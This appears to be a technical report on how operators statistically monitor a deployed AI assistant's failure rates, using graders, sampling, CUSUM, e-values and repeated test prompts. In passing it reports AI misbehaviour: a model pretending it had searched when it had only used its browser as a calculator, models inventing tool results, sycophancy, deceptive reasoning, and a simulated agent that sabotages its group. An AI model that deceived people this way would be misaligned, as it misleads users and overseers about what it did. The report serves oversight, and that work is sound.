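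The operator could collect fresh human labels after every change. Fiedler recommends separate labels for each model, and with them prediction-powered inference at least got the direction right in biology, though it put Gemma's lead at about 14 points. But labelling is slow. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), people needed 5 to 10 minutes to rate ten responses to one conversation, or 80 to 170 hours for 1,000 conversations. Even at one minute for each of the assistant's conversations, labelling 10,000 would take about 170 hours and find only about ten breaches if the breach rate were at the limit. The operator also has to know that a change has happened, and providers do not always announce changes. Having people label a small sample every day would cover unannounced changes, but collecting enough breaches to compare would take a long time.

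When the number of flags rises, an easier first step is to read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If real breaches have doubled, about 76 of 500 sampled flags will be genuine. If specificity has fallen to 98.9%, about 38 will be. Reviewers who read 240 conversations a day could tell which has happened in about two days, without any earlier calibration.

Checking the conversations that the grader flags doesn't reveal the breaches it misses, and an update may introduce a kind of breach that nobody told the grader to look for. Before April 2025, for example, few operators would have asked a grader to flag flattery. To find missed breaches, people also have to read conversations that the grader has passed. The assistant's grader passes 98,911 a day, of which ten contain a breach, so reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 of them, on average, to find one.

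## Sampling live conversations and counting rare failures

Reading all of the assistant's conversations, at one minute each, would take more than 200 people working full time. An operator that wants human verdicts therefore has to use a sample, and the sample must be surprisingly large when failures are rare.

### Why graders see only part of the traffic

A model can grade all of a service's traffic if the operator pays for the compute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors every request from outside users in which that model uses tools, "with significant compute cost". To estimate failure rates, OpenAI has used samples. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew up to 700,000 ChatGPT conversations per model and had GPT-5 check the last answer in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.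 Each kind had its own grading prompt, so the largest sample required about 14 million verdicts.

Privacy rules shrink the pool further. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, enterprise customers and everything sent through the API, and for technical reasons they dropped conversations with attached files. The resulting rates therefore do not describe the traffic of businesses on the API or an enterprise plan, which are the customers most likely to want a service agreement.

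An operator may also learn late, or never, whether an answer was correct. A user who gets the wrong tax deadline may find out months later and never tell the operator.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen conversations and find no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the breach rate. To show that the assistant is within its 0.1% limit, reviewers need about 3,000 conversations with no breach, or 12 to 13 days' work at 240 a day. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000, or four months' work.

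Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same rule to a sample of 100,000 conversations. A behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

A good service can easily fail this test. If the assistant's true rate were 0.05%, half its limit, it would have only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean conversations. One breach raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the reviewers would then have to read about 4,700 conversations in total without finding a second. The rule also assumes that the reviewers catch every breach. If they caught only 90%, the bound for a clean sample would be 3.3/n.

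Finding a kind of failure that nobody has defined yet takes more data, because an auditor can overlook a single odd answer. Williams and colleagues wanted any new kind of misbehaviour to appear at least ten times in their sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. For 95% confidence, they needed about 20 expected occurrences of each kind. The bound therefore becomes 20/n, which is again about 0.003% for 700,000 conversations.

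They also assumed that their automated audit would notice anything that appeared ten times. The evidence for this is one retrospective case, in which the audit would have caught GPT-5.1's habit, before release, of using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

Some failures are too rare to catch reliably with a sample of practical size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations has about a one in ten chance of including it. If such a failure could be catastrophic, the operator has to look for it with targeted tests.

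### Telling 0.2% from 0.1%

An alarm has to detect a change from the usual rate. Suppose the operator knows that the assistant normally breaches policy in 0.1% of conversations and wants to notice a rise to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. The number of conversations it needs is approximately

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

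where p₀ is the usual rate and p₁ the higher one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

With an error-free grader, the required sample is about 8,000 conversations. A sample of that size contains about eight breaches at the usual rate and 16 if the rate doubles, and the alarm goes off at 13. Because breaches come in whole numbers, the chances of a false alarm (about 6%) and of catching the doubling (about 81%) differ slightly from those requested. Reviewers who read 240 conversations a day would need about 33 days to get through the sample.

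The assistant's model grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so the formula uses the observed rates, 1.089% and 1.178%. Because these rates are so close, the operator needs about 86,000 conversations.

| Rise from 0.1% to | Conversations with an error-free grader | Conversations with the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 28,600 | 341,000 |
| 0.2% | 8,000 | 86,000 |
| 0.3% | 2,400 | 22,000 |

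The model grader is still much quicker, because 86,000 conversations are only 21 hours of traffic. But the formula assumes that the usual observed rate is known and constant, so it does not account for a change in the grader's specificity. With a specificity of 99.99%, the operator would need only about 9,700 conversations, which the assistant handles in under two and a half hours. These figures are for a single test, and an operator that tests every day will get more false alarms.

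### Reading the suspicious conversations first

Reviewers find far more breaches if they concentrate on conversations that the grader has flagged. The operator can still estimate the overall rate, provided it knows how likely each conversation was to reach a reviewer. It weights the two groups by their share of traffic:

breach rate = share flagged × breach rate among flagged + share passed × breach rate among passed.

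If reviewers read 120 flagged and 120 passed conversations a day for 30 days, they would find about 298 breaches among the flagged ones. A random sample of the same total size, 7,200, would contain about seven. Each flagged conversation they read represents about nine in the traffic, and each passed one represents 824. The standard error of the estimate is 0.017 percentage points, compared with 0.037 for the random sample. The same grader saved only 7% of the human labels when reviewers read conversations at random, so it is much more useful for choosing which conversations people read.

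The estimate is weakest for the conversations that the grader passes. In about 70% of months the reviewers would find no breach among the 3,600 passed conversations and would estimate the breach rate at about 0.09%. In most other months they would find one, which alone would raise the estimate by 0.027 percentage points. Even if all 3,600 were clean, by the 3/n rule there could still be about 80 missed breaches a day, including any new kind that the grader doesn't recognise. The estimate would be most precise if the reviewers spent about three quarters of their time on passed conversations.

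A failure rate on a set of difficult cases can't be converted into a live rate unless the cases' weights are known. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in OpenAI's test of difficult cases, but Williams and colleagues found harassment in 0.063% of its live answers. The test also predicted poorly whether live rates would rise or fall. For 13 changes in live rates by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the test scores moved in the right direction in seven. When Williams and colleagues took a uniform sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the last answer, they predicted the direction correctly in 12.

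For very rare failures, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, but they have not yet tried this.

### When failures come in clusters

The formulas above treat every graded item as independent. If a conversation that goes wrong tends to go wrong throughout, reviewers who read five answers from each of 600 conversations and find no failures have only 600 independent observations. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.5%, rather than the 0.1% they would get by treating all 3,000 answers as independent.

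Survey statisticians measure this loss by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items from each cluster and ρ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly items in the same cluster resemble each other. If the assistant's 8,000 sampled conversations came from 800 users, ten from each, and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The sample would then be equivalent to about 2,200 independent conversations, far too few to detect a doubling reliably.

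An operator can avoid most of this by taking only one conversation per user and one answer per conversation, with weights to correct for heavy users. A random sample of 240 from a day's 100,000 conversations will rarely include the same person twice anyway.

Clustering is harder to avoid when a model grades all the traffic. The count of the 100 breaches a day would typically vary by about ten if each came from a different user, but by about 32 if ten people were responsible for ten each. A harmless fluctuation could then look like a serious problem. Such clustering is quite plausible, since somebody who finds a way around the rules will probably use it again. Anthropic's routing bug also produced clusters, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

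### Live failure rates for four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues report the number of bad answers per 100,000 that the reasoning versions of the models gave in live traffic between August 2025 and March 2026.

| Kind of bad answer | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
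| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

A large company can therefore estimate rates well below 0.1% in live traffic. Some of the changes are far too big to be chance. For example, answers in which the model misstated or invented the results of its tools rose from 65 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 207 for GPT-5.4. The apparent improvement on self-harm between the same two models is much less certain, because it is based on about ten cases in the first sample and 26 in the second.

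The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 answers in 100,000, so it wrongly flagged at most that many, and its specificity on this traffic must have been about 99.996% or better. The 99% assumed for the assistant may therefore be too pessimistic for a narrow, well-defined rule. Still, when flags are this rare, a large share of them could be false. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but Williams and colleagues report the graders' raw output without correcting it for errors.

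The 11 categories of disallowed content together account for at most 0.31% of GPT-5.4's answers, about three times the assistant's limit of 0.1% of conversations. The comparison is rough because the units and rules differ, but 0.1% is evidently not a lax target.

The rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions. Whatever the cause, the sample size formula's assumption of a constant baseline is optimistic.

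### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often people show signs of serious distress and how much an update to GPT-5 had improved the answers they got.

| Signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in inadequate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
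| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These figures count users. For the model's failures, OpenAI gave only the relative improvement. A 65% fall could be from 60% of answers to 21%, or from 3% to about 1%, and a customer would need to know which to set a threshold.

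The estimates also depend on disputed judgements. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. A fall of 65% is still believable despite that much disagreement, but a small deterioration could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to detect enough of these conversations, and warns that its figures "may change materially" as its methods and users change.

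Results on difficult test conversations could not replace the live estimate. In the mental health test, compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92%, so inadequate answers fell by 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in live traffic.

Williams and colleagues later published an absolute figure for GPT-5.4, with 5.2 answers per 100,000 reinforcing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Dividing this by the 10 messages per 100,000 that showed signs of psychosis or mania would not show that the model gets half of these cases wrong, because the two figures cover different models and groups of users and use different definitions.

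### Factual errors and deception

Factual errors are common enough to measure with a small sample. On prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found at least one major error in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o and 11.6% from gpt-5-main, both faster, non-reasoning models, and in 4.8% from gpt-5-thinking. By the formula above, an operator with an error-free grader could detect a doubling of the 4.8% rate with about 160 responses, and a rise to 6% with about 2,100.

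The model that graded these responses is the weaker part. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people who checked its verdicts on individual claims agreed with it 75% of the time, and that where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But the grader judged only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims to be wrong. If people found even fewer errors, the two could have disagreed on at most about 9% of that model's typical claims, not 25%. The validation sample presumably contained many more doubtful claims than usual, so the 75% is not much evidence of the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers.

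OpenAI also used a model to look for deception in the reasoning that its models write before they answer. In a representative set of conversations, it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is in the dataset, so if deception was more common there than in real traffic, a larger share of the live flags would be false.

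The card does report a measurement of sycophancy in live answers. In a random sample from early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying users. OpenAI again published only the relative change.

More recent system cards are less informative about factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra both describe tests of the models on conversations in which users had reported a mistake. These tests show whether a new model repeats old errors, but both cards make clear that the conversations are not representative of live traffic.

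### What outsiders can check

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 46.6 of every 100,000 answers from the model would break its harassment policy. The live rate was 63.4 per 100,000, so the forecast was reasonable, but only OpenAI could check it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast 8.6 per 100,000, about a seventh of GPT-5.4's live rate. The model may have improved a great deal, or OpenAI may have changed how it measures. OpenAI says it has changed its simulation too much since GPT-5.5 to check that model's forecasts fairly. A customer with a contract based on these rates could not tell which explanation was right.

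Honest mistakes are hard to spot from outside too. When Williams and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, they recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, although they had measured 267.7. Nobody without access to the data could have noticed the error. They found and disclosed it themselves, even though correcting it weakened their results.

Outsiders can roughly estimate failure rates from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in live traffic. The estimates were typically within a factor of three, but the errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tool use and carrying out tasks. Even estimates within a factor of three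 may be good enough only for comparing models. They are too imprecise for enforcing a limit, since the true rate behind an estimate of 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.3%.

### YouTube and Meta

Social media companies were publishing rates of this kind before chatbots became popular. In 2021 YouTube introduced its "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. It samples views at random and has reviewers judge the videos. For the last quarter of 2020 the rate was 0.16% to 0.18%, down from 0.63% to 0.72% three years earlier. Meta's measure, "prevalence", is also a share of views. On Facebook, hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020 and 0.03% a year later.

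These rates are close to the assistant's limit and depend on judgements about content, so human review of samples can support regular reporting at this level. For some rarer kinds of content, such as terrorism, Meta found too few violations to estimate the rate precisely and published only an upper limit of 0.05% of views.

Counting views gives more weight to content that many people see. One popular video can therefore account for many violations, and reviewers need to judge it only once. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so each judgement covers only one person's answer. Outsiders can also look up many of the videos and posts themselves, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private.

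The accounting firm EY audited Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly by its own published criteria. EY did not assess whether Meta's rules on hate speech were the right ones.

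## Deciding when a change in a rate should raise an alarm

Quarterly figures like Meta's are frequent enough for a public report, but an operator that wants to stop a problem early has to check new grades every day and decide whether they justify calling an engineer. It can compare the measured rate with an agreed limit, such as the assistant's 0.1%, or with a baseline, the service's usual failure rate.

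### Limits and baselines

Burn-rate alarms compare failures with a limit, so they miss any worsening that stays within it. Suppose the assistant usually breaches policy in 0.02% of conversations and the rate creeps up to 0.09%. Breaches rise from 20 a day to 90, but the service still meets its objective and no alarm should go off. If the limit is loose, the alarm may not work at all. Google points out that a service with a 90% target could never trigger the one-hour rule, because even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour. An operator that tolerated factual errors in 10% of answers would have the same problem.

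A fixed baseline of 0.02% would expose the gradual rise, but it can also raise many alarms about acceptable changes, because traffic and models change constantly, often for good reasons. The operator can instead use a moving baseline, recalculated from recent data, but this can miss a slow rise. Suppose the operator compares each week's rate with the average of the previous four weeks and sets the alarm at a 50% increase. If breaches grow by 5% a week, each week is only 13% above the baseline and the alarm never goes off, although the rate climbs from 0.02% to 0.25% within a year. The 0.1% limit would catch this rise after 33 weeks. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found both weaknesses in simulated groups of AI agents. Fixed limits flagged ordinary learning, and moving limits mostly missed an agent programmed to sabotage the group gradually.

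A baseline must also come from a period when the service was working properly. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for declining quality within long conversations, but the decline started at the first turn, so no such period existed. A rule that adds up small deviations from the baseline detected six of 18 declining conversations with one model and one of 18 with another. A threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised false alarms in six and three of the 12 stable conversations.

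Finally, a departure from the baseline may be harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore recommends a warning only when a chosen measure of harm has risen significantly, regardless of what else has changed. The method also allows for a tolerance, so with a usual rate of 0.02% and a tolerance of 0.03 percentage points, the assistant's alarm would go off above 0.05%. This alarm works well alongside one for the 0.1% limit, provided that the operator changes the baseline only by deliberate decision.

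### Why repeated checking produces false alarms

Suppose the operator tracks over-refusal, harmful compliance, factual errors and policy breaches separately in five languages, which makes 20 indicators. It tests each at the 5% level, so an indicator that hasn't changed still has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. If none has changed, each round of tests produces one false alarm on average, and with independent indicators there is a 64% chance of at least one. Daily testing would produce about 365 false alarms a year. Testing each indicator at 0.25% instead (a Bonferroni correction) would still produce about 18 a year and make real changes harder to detect.

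Checking a single indicator repeatedly has a similar effect. An ordinary significance test keeps its 5% false-positive rate only if the operator fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use such tests for continuous monitoring, since every extra look makes it more likely that a significant result will occur by chance.

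In experiments on fixed, human-labelled examples, Li measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. One method ran a test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new score. In streams of only about 240 scores where nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams for chatbot answers and 67% of those for summaries. When Li changed the grader partway through, some of the alarms that looked like quick detections had gone off before the change.

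### Control charts and CUSUM

Suppose error-free reviewers grade 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day, about four times as many as the reviewers in earlier examples could read. If breaches occur at the 0.1% limit, the reviewers will find one a day on average. Burn-rate alarms would be useless on such a small sample because the one-hour rule would page an engineer for nearly every breach.

Factories have long used control charts for this kind of problem. The operator plots each day's count and sets an upper limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. Here the standard deviation is about one breach, which puts the limit at about four. If the operator sets the alarm at five breaches in a day, chance alone will trigger it about once in nine months. If the rate doubles to 0.2%, the alarm takes 19 days on average to go off. It is slow because the operator checks each day's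 count separately, so three breaches a day for a week would not trigger it.

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps the evidence from earlier days. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 to detect a change quickly without too many false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as a case of the same problem.

For the assistant, the rule compares two possible breach rates, 0.1% and 0.2%. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recent grades are if the rate is 0.2% than if it is 0.1%. The ratio starts at 1, and the operator updates it as follows:

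- For a breach, multiply the ratio by 2, because a breach is twice as probable at the higher rate.
- For a clean conversation, multiply it by 0.999, which is 99.8% divided by 99.9%.
- If the ratio has fallen below 1, set it back to 1.
- If it has reached 100, raise the alarm.

Seven breaches in quick succession are enough to raise the alarm, since each one doubles the ratio and seven doublings multiply it by 128. A thousand clean conversations in a row reduce the ratio by 63%. The name comes from doing the same calculation with logarithms, which turns the multiplications into a sum.

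Resetting the ratio to 1 prevents a good record from hiding a later problem. Without the reset, a month at the usual rate would typically leave the ratio near 1/10,000, and if the rate then doubled, the ratio would take about 24 days just to return to 1. With the reset, the assistant's alarm goes off falsely about once in 13 months and takes 10 to 12 days to detect a doubling, so it has fewer false alarms and faster detection than the control chart.

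### How long a doubling goes unnoticed

The usual approximation for the delay, in graded conversations, is

delay = ln(100) ÷ [p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))],

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The expression in square brackets is the average amount by which one conversation raises the logarithm of the ratio after the change. For an error-free grader it is 0.000387, so the delay is 4.605 ÷ 0.000387, or about 11,900 conversations. At 1,000 a day this takes about 12 days, during which the assistant produces some 1,200 more breaches than usual across all its traffic.

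The model grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so the observed rate rises only from 1.089% to 1.178%. Most flags are false, so each one multiplies the ratio by just 1.08. The delay grows to about 129 days, while the one-hour burn-rate rule pages an engineer within 52 seconds of a total outage.

Larger changes are much easier to catch. The table assumes that the operator has tuned the rule to the size of the rise and again grades 1,000 conversations a day:

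| Rise from 0.1% to | Delay with an error-free grader | Delay with the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 days | 129 days |
| 0.3% | 3.5 days | 33 days |
| 0.5% | 1.1 days | 8.6 days |
| 1% | 8 hours | 1.9 days |
| 2% | 3 hours | 12 hours |

The breach rate has to reach about 0.54% to be detected within a day with the error-free grader, and about 1.4% with the model grader. For small changes, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change. With the model grader, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about a quarter as long to detect as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the change is twice as large.

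These estimates of the delay are somewhat high because the formula leaves out the resets. An exact calculation for CUSUM gives about 10 days to detect a doubling with the error-free grader and about 101 days with the model grader. An alarm ratio of 100 is also stricter than necessary for the model grader, since it would produce a false alarm only about once in seven years. If the operator lowered the ratio to about 17, there would be one false alarm in 13 months, as with the error-free grader, but detecting a doubling would still take about 54 days.

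The model could also grade all 100,000 conversations a day, which would cut the 129 days to about 31 hours. This would work only if the grader never changed, because a fall in its specificity from 99% to 98.9% would trigger the same alarm in about 25 hours, sooner than a real doubling would.

### E-values

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis, such as "the breach rate is at most 0.1%". *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

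The assistant's likelihood ratio is an e-value if the operator never resets it. It equals the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets all of it on each conversation. A breach doubles the money, and a clean conversation multiplies it by 0.999. If the true rate is 0.1%, each bet multiplies the money by an average of 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 0.999, which is 1 apart from rounding. The gambler therefore breaks even on average at that rate and loses on average at any lower rate.

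The mathematician Jean Ville proved that in a game like this, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. The operator can therefore check the results after every conversation and still have a total false alarm chance of at most 1%. This holds even if the breach rate varies, as long as it stays at or below 0.1%. To watch for a change from a baseline instead, the operator can replace the limit with the baseline. If the assistant's usual breach rate were 0.05%, error-free reviewers grading 1,000 conversations a day would notice a rise to 0.1% in about 24 days.

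A service that runs for years needs the resets, but they weaken the guarantee. Resetting amounts to starting a new gambler at every step and watching whoever has the most money. Eventually one of them will get lucky and set off a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that with an alarm at 100, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 steps, or at least 100 days if one gambler starts each day. The assistant's 13 months are well above that minimum.

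E-values also help with the 20 indicators. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if the indicators are related, so the operator can average all 20 and raise the alarm when the average reaches 100. *Recipes for Calibration Checks* lists needing no correction as an advantage. However, if only one indicator has changed, averaging delays the alarm, because that indicator's e-value has to reach about 2,000 to bring the average to 100. For the doubling with an error-free grader, the delay increases from 12 days to about 20.

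### Tests of sequential monitors

Li compared how well an e-value monitor and two older methods detected a switch from one version of a grading model to another. Li set the threshold for Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, using separate streams in which nothing changed. In each cell, the first figure is for chatbot answers and the second is for summaries. The delay is measured in live items.

| Method | False alarms in unchanged streams | Switch detected | Median delay |
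|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated 5% test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 130, 168 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 555, 550 |
| E-values | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 498, 555 |

The e-value monitor was clearly best here, but it needed about 500 items to detect a change in average scores of at most 0.07. It needed only 120 to 140 items to detect an artificial drop of 0.25.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a small model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, their monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 that only another model had graded. From step 200, the researchers added questions that were too hard for the monitored model. The true average error rate since the start exceeded the permitted level at step 280, and the monitor raised its alarm at about step 500. With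 the labelled answers alone, the alarm came at about step 530, so the 15 extra grades per step brought it forward by only about 30 steps. Better graders brought it forward by more. When the stream of questions did not change, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

The delay of 220 steps required only 220 human labels, less than a day's work for the assistant's reviewers, but the rise in errors was very large. The monitor is also slow to react after a long good period, because it tracks the average error rate since deployment. If the assistant's breach rate had been 0.05% for 300 days and then jumped to 0.2%, the average would take another 150 days to reach 0.1%. CUSUM avoids this delay by discarding the earlier good record.

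Some researchers try to monitor without labels, as in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rest on assumptions that are difficult to check. In their test on gradually noisier photographs, a label-free monitor never raised an alarm, while their own monitor raised one about 160 steps after the error rate crossed the permitted level.

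*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that continuously monitors companies hosting copies of the same open-weight model. The program sends requests to the cheapest host whose answers are good enough and suspends a host whose answers get worse. In simulations based on recorded answers, a program that instead retested every host every 400 rounds sent 14.3% of requests to a substandard host, because a host could deteriorate just after passing. With continuous monitoring, the share was less than 1%. Adding the same monitor to the periodic program reduced its share to 0.3–0.5%, so the monitor was responsible for most of the improvement. These results depended on honest grades, and a grader that consistently overrated a weak host could keep it in service. No host got worse during a 36-hour live test, so the test provided no evidence about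 detection, but the program wrongly suspended some hosts on the basis of very few answers.

Zhou and colleagues designed a monitor to detect changes that nobody has thought to measure. Before each new item arrives, the monitor uses earlier items to guess what has changed, and bets on that guess. They tested it on clinical notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, together with the doctors' edits. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that revised their guesses detected the update substantially faster than those that always tested for the same change. The doctors thought the notes had improved, so an alarm of this kind shows that the service has changed, but somebody still has to judge whether it is worse.

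Alarms that accumulate evidence are less useful for stopping a single harmful conversation. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used a safety model to score conversations and solutions as they unfolded. A simple threshold on the score, set with labelled examples, detected about as many failures as monitors based on e-values, and detected them earlier. An operator could sensibly use a threshold to interrupt individual answers and a CUSUM or e-value alarm to detect changes in the overall rate.

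### Finding the cause of an alarm

A rise in the assistant's measured breach rate can come from a change in the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to it), the traffic or the grader. *WATCH* (2025) argues that a good monitor should help identify the cause, because the right response depends on it. For example, rolling back the model won't help if the rate rose because the grader became stricter.

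The operator can narrow down the cause with reference samples that hold some parts of the system fixed. For the grader, these are the old, human-labelled conversations that Li has the current grader score again. For the model and the system prompt, the operator can keep a set of test prompts, which are fixed requests, and send them to the live service. Sending the same prompts with a saved copy of the old system prompt then separates those two causes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, combine fixed prompts with e-values in this way to detect changes in a model service. If only one thing has changed, the results should look like this:

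| What has changed | Old conversations, graded again | Test prompts, current system prompt | Test prompts, old system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Different | Different | Different |
| Model | Same | Different | Different |
| System prompt | Same | Different | Same |
| Traffic | Same | Same | Same |

If all three samples look the same, the most likely explanation is a change in traffic, which the operator can check by comparing the case mix before and after. A change in traffic caused the alarm in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the questions became harder while the model stayed the same. The alarm was still useful because the model was giving more wrong answers.

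The samples used to check the grader have to be large enough to reveal a change in it before the operator draws a conclusion. Li made a grader much harsher and tested whether the method would attribute the change in scores to the grader or the product. With 200 labelled examples and one regrading for every five live items, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in none of 120 runs on chatbot answers and six of 120 on summaries. With 50 examples and a quarter as many regradings, it did so in 98 and 112 runs, because the live scores fell so quickly that the product alarm went off long before the small sample showed a change in the grader. Waiting longer after a product alarm also helps. In Li's test with a stricter grading prompt, waiting for 300 more items instead of 50 reduced wrong verdicts on chatbot answers from 29 to 10 out of 120.

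Even 200 examples are far too few to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and reading a random sample of the flagged conversations remains the better check.

CUSUM also helps to date the change. The best estimate of when it began is the last moment at which the ratio stood at 1, although for small changes this can be wrong by days. The operator can compare this date with its record of updates to the model, the system prompt, the grader and the servers. Doing this routinely might have led Anthropic's engineers to the load balancing change of August 2025 sooner.

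## Repeated test prompts and the detection of model changes

A customer or an outside auditor can monitor an AI service by sending the same test prompts on a schedule to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves a named model, and comparing the answers over time. Companies that run websites often monitor them similarly, with a script that logs in and places a dummy order every few minutes. Engineers call this a synthetic transaction.

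Because the test prompts never vary, a change in case mix can't affect the results, and nobody has to read private conversations. Testers can also choose prompts that the model often gets wrong, so that fewer answers are needed to detect a change. If the assistant breaches policy on 20% of its test prompts, about 110 answers are enough to detect a rise to 30%, by the sample size formula used earlier for live conversations. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in live traffic takes about 8,000. As with other difficult cases, the failure rate on these prompts can't be converted into a live rate.

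People repeat prompts to find out whether a provider has changed a model and whether the model's safety behaviour has got worse. Almost any prompt, even a single letter, will reveal a change. Measuring safety takes a grader and prompts about safety, so it costs far more than detecting a change.

### One token an hour

Some providers return the model's log probabilities for the most likely tokens along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes from these numbers, using the letter "x" as the prompt and requesting one token of output. Retraining usually alters all of a model's weights, so it should slightly shift the probabilities after "x", whatever the retraining was for.

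The probabilities also vary a little between identical requests, because the chip and the other requests it is processing affect the rounding. The monitor therefore compares two groups of responses. It averages each token's log probability within each group and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences over all tokens. A permutation test then checks whether the statistic could be due to chance. It repeatedly shuffles the responses into two random groups, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the original.

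To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of them. They report the AUC, the probability that the statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing longer written answers scored 0.670. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, but log-probability tracking is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost $0.14 a year using log-probability tracking with the prompt "x", compared with $332 using the algebra questions.

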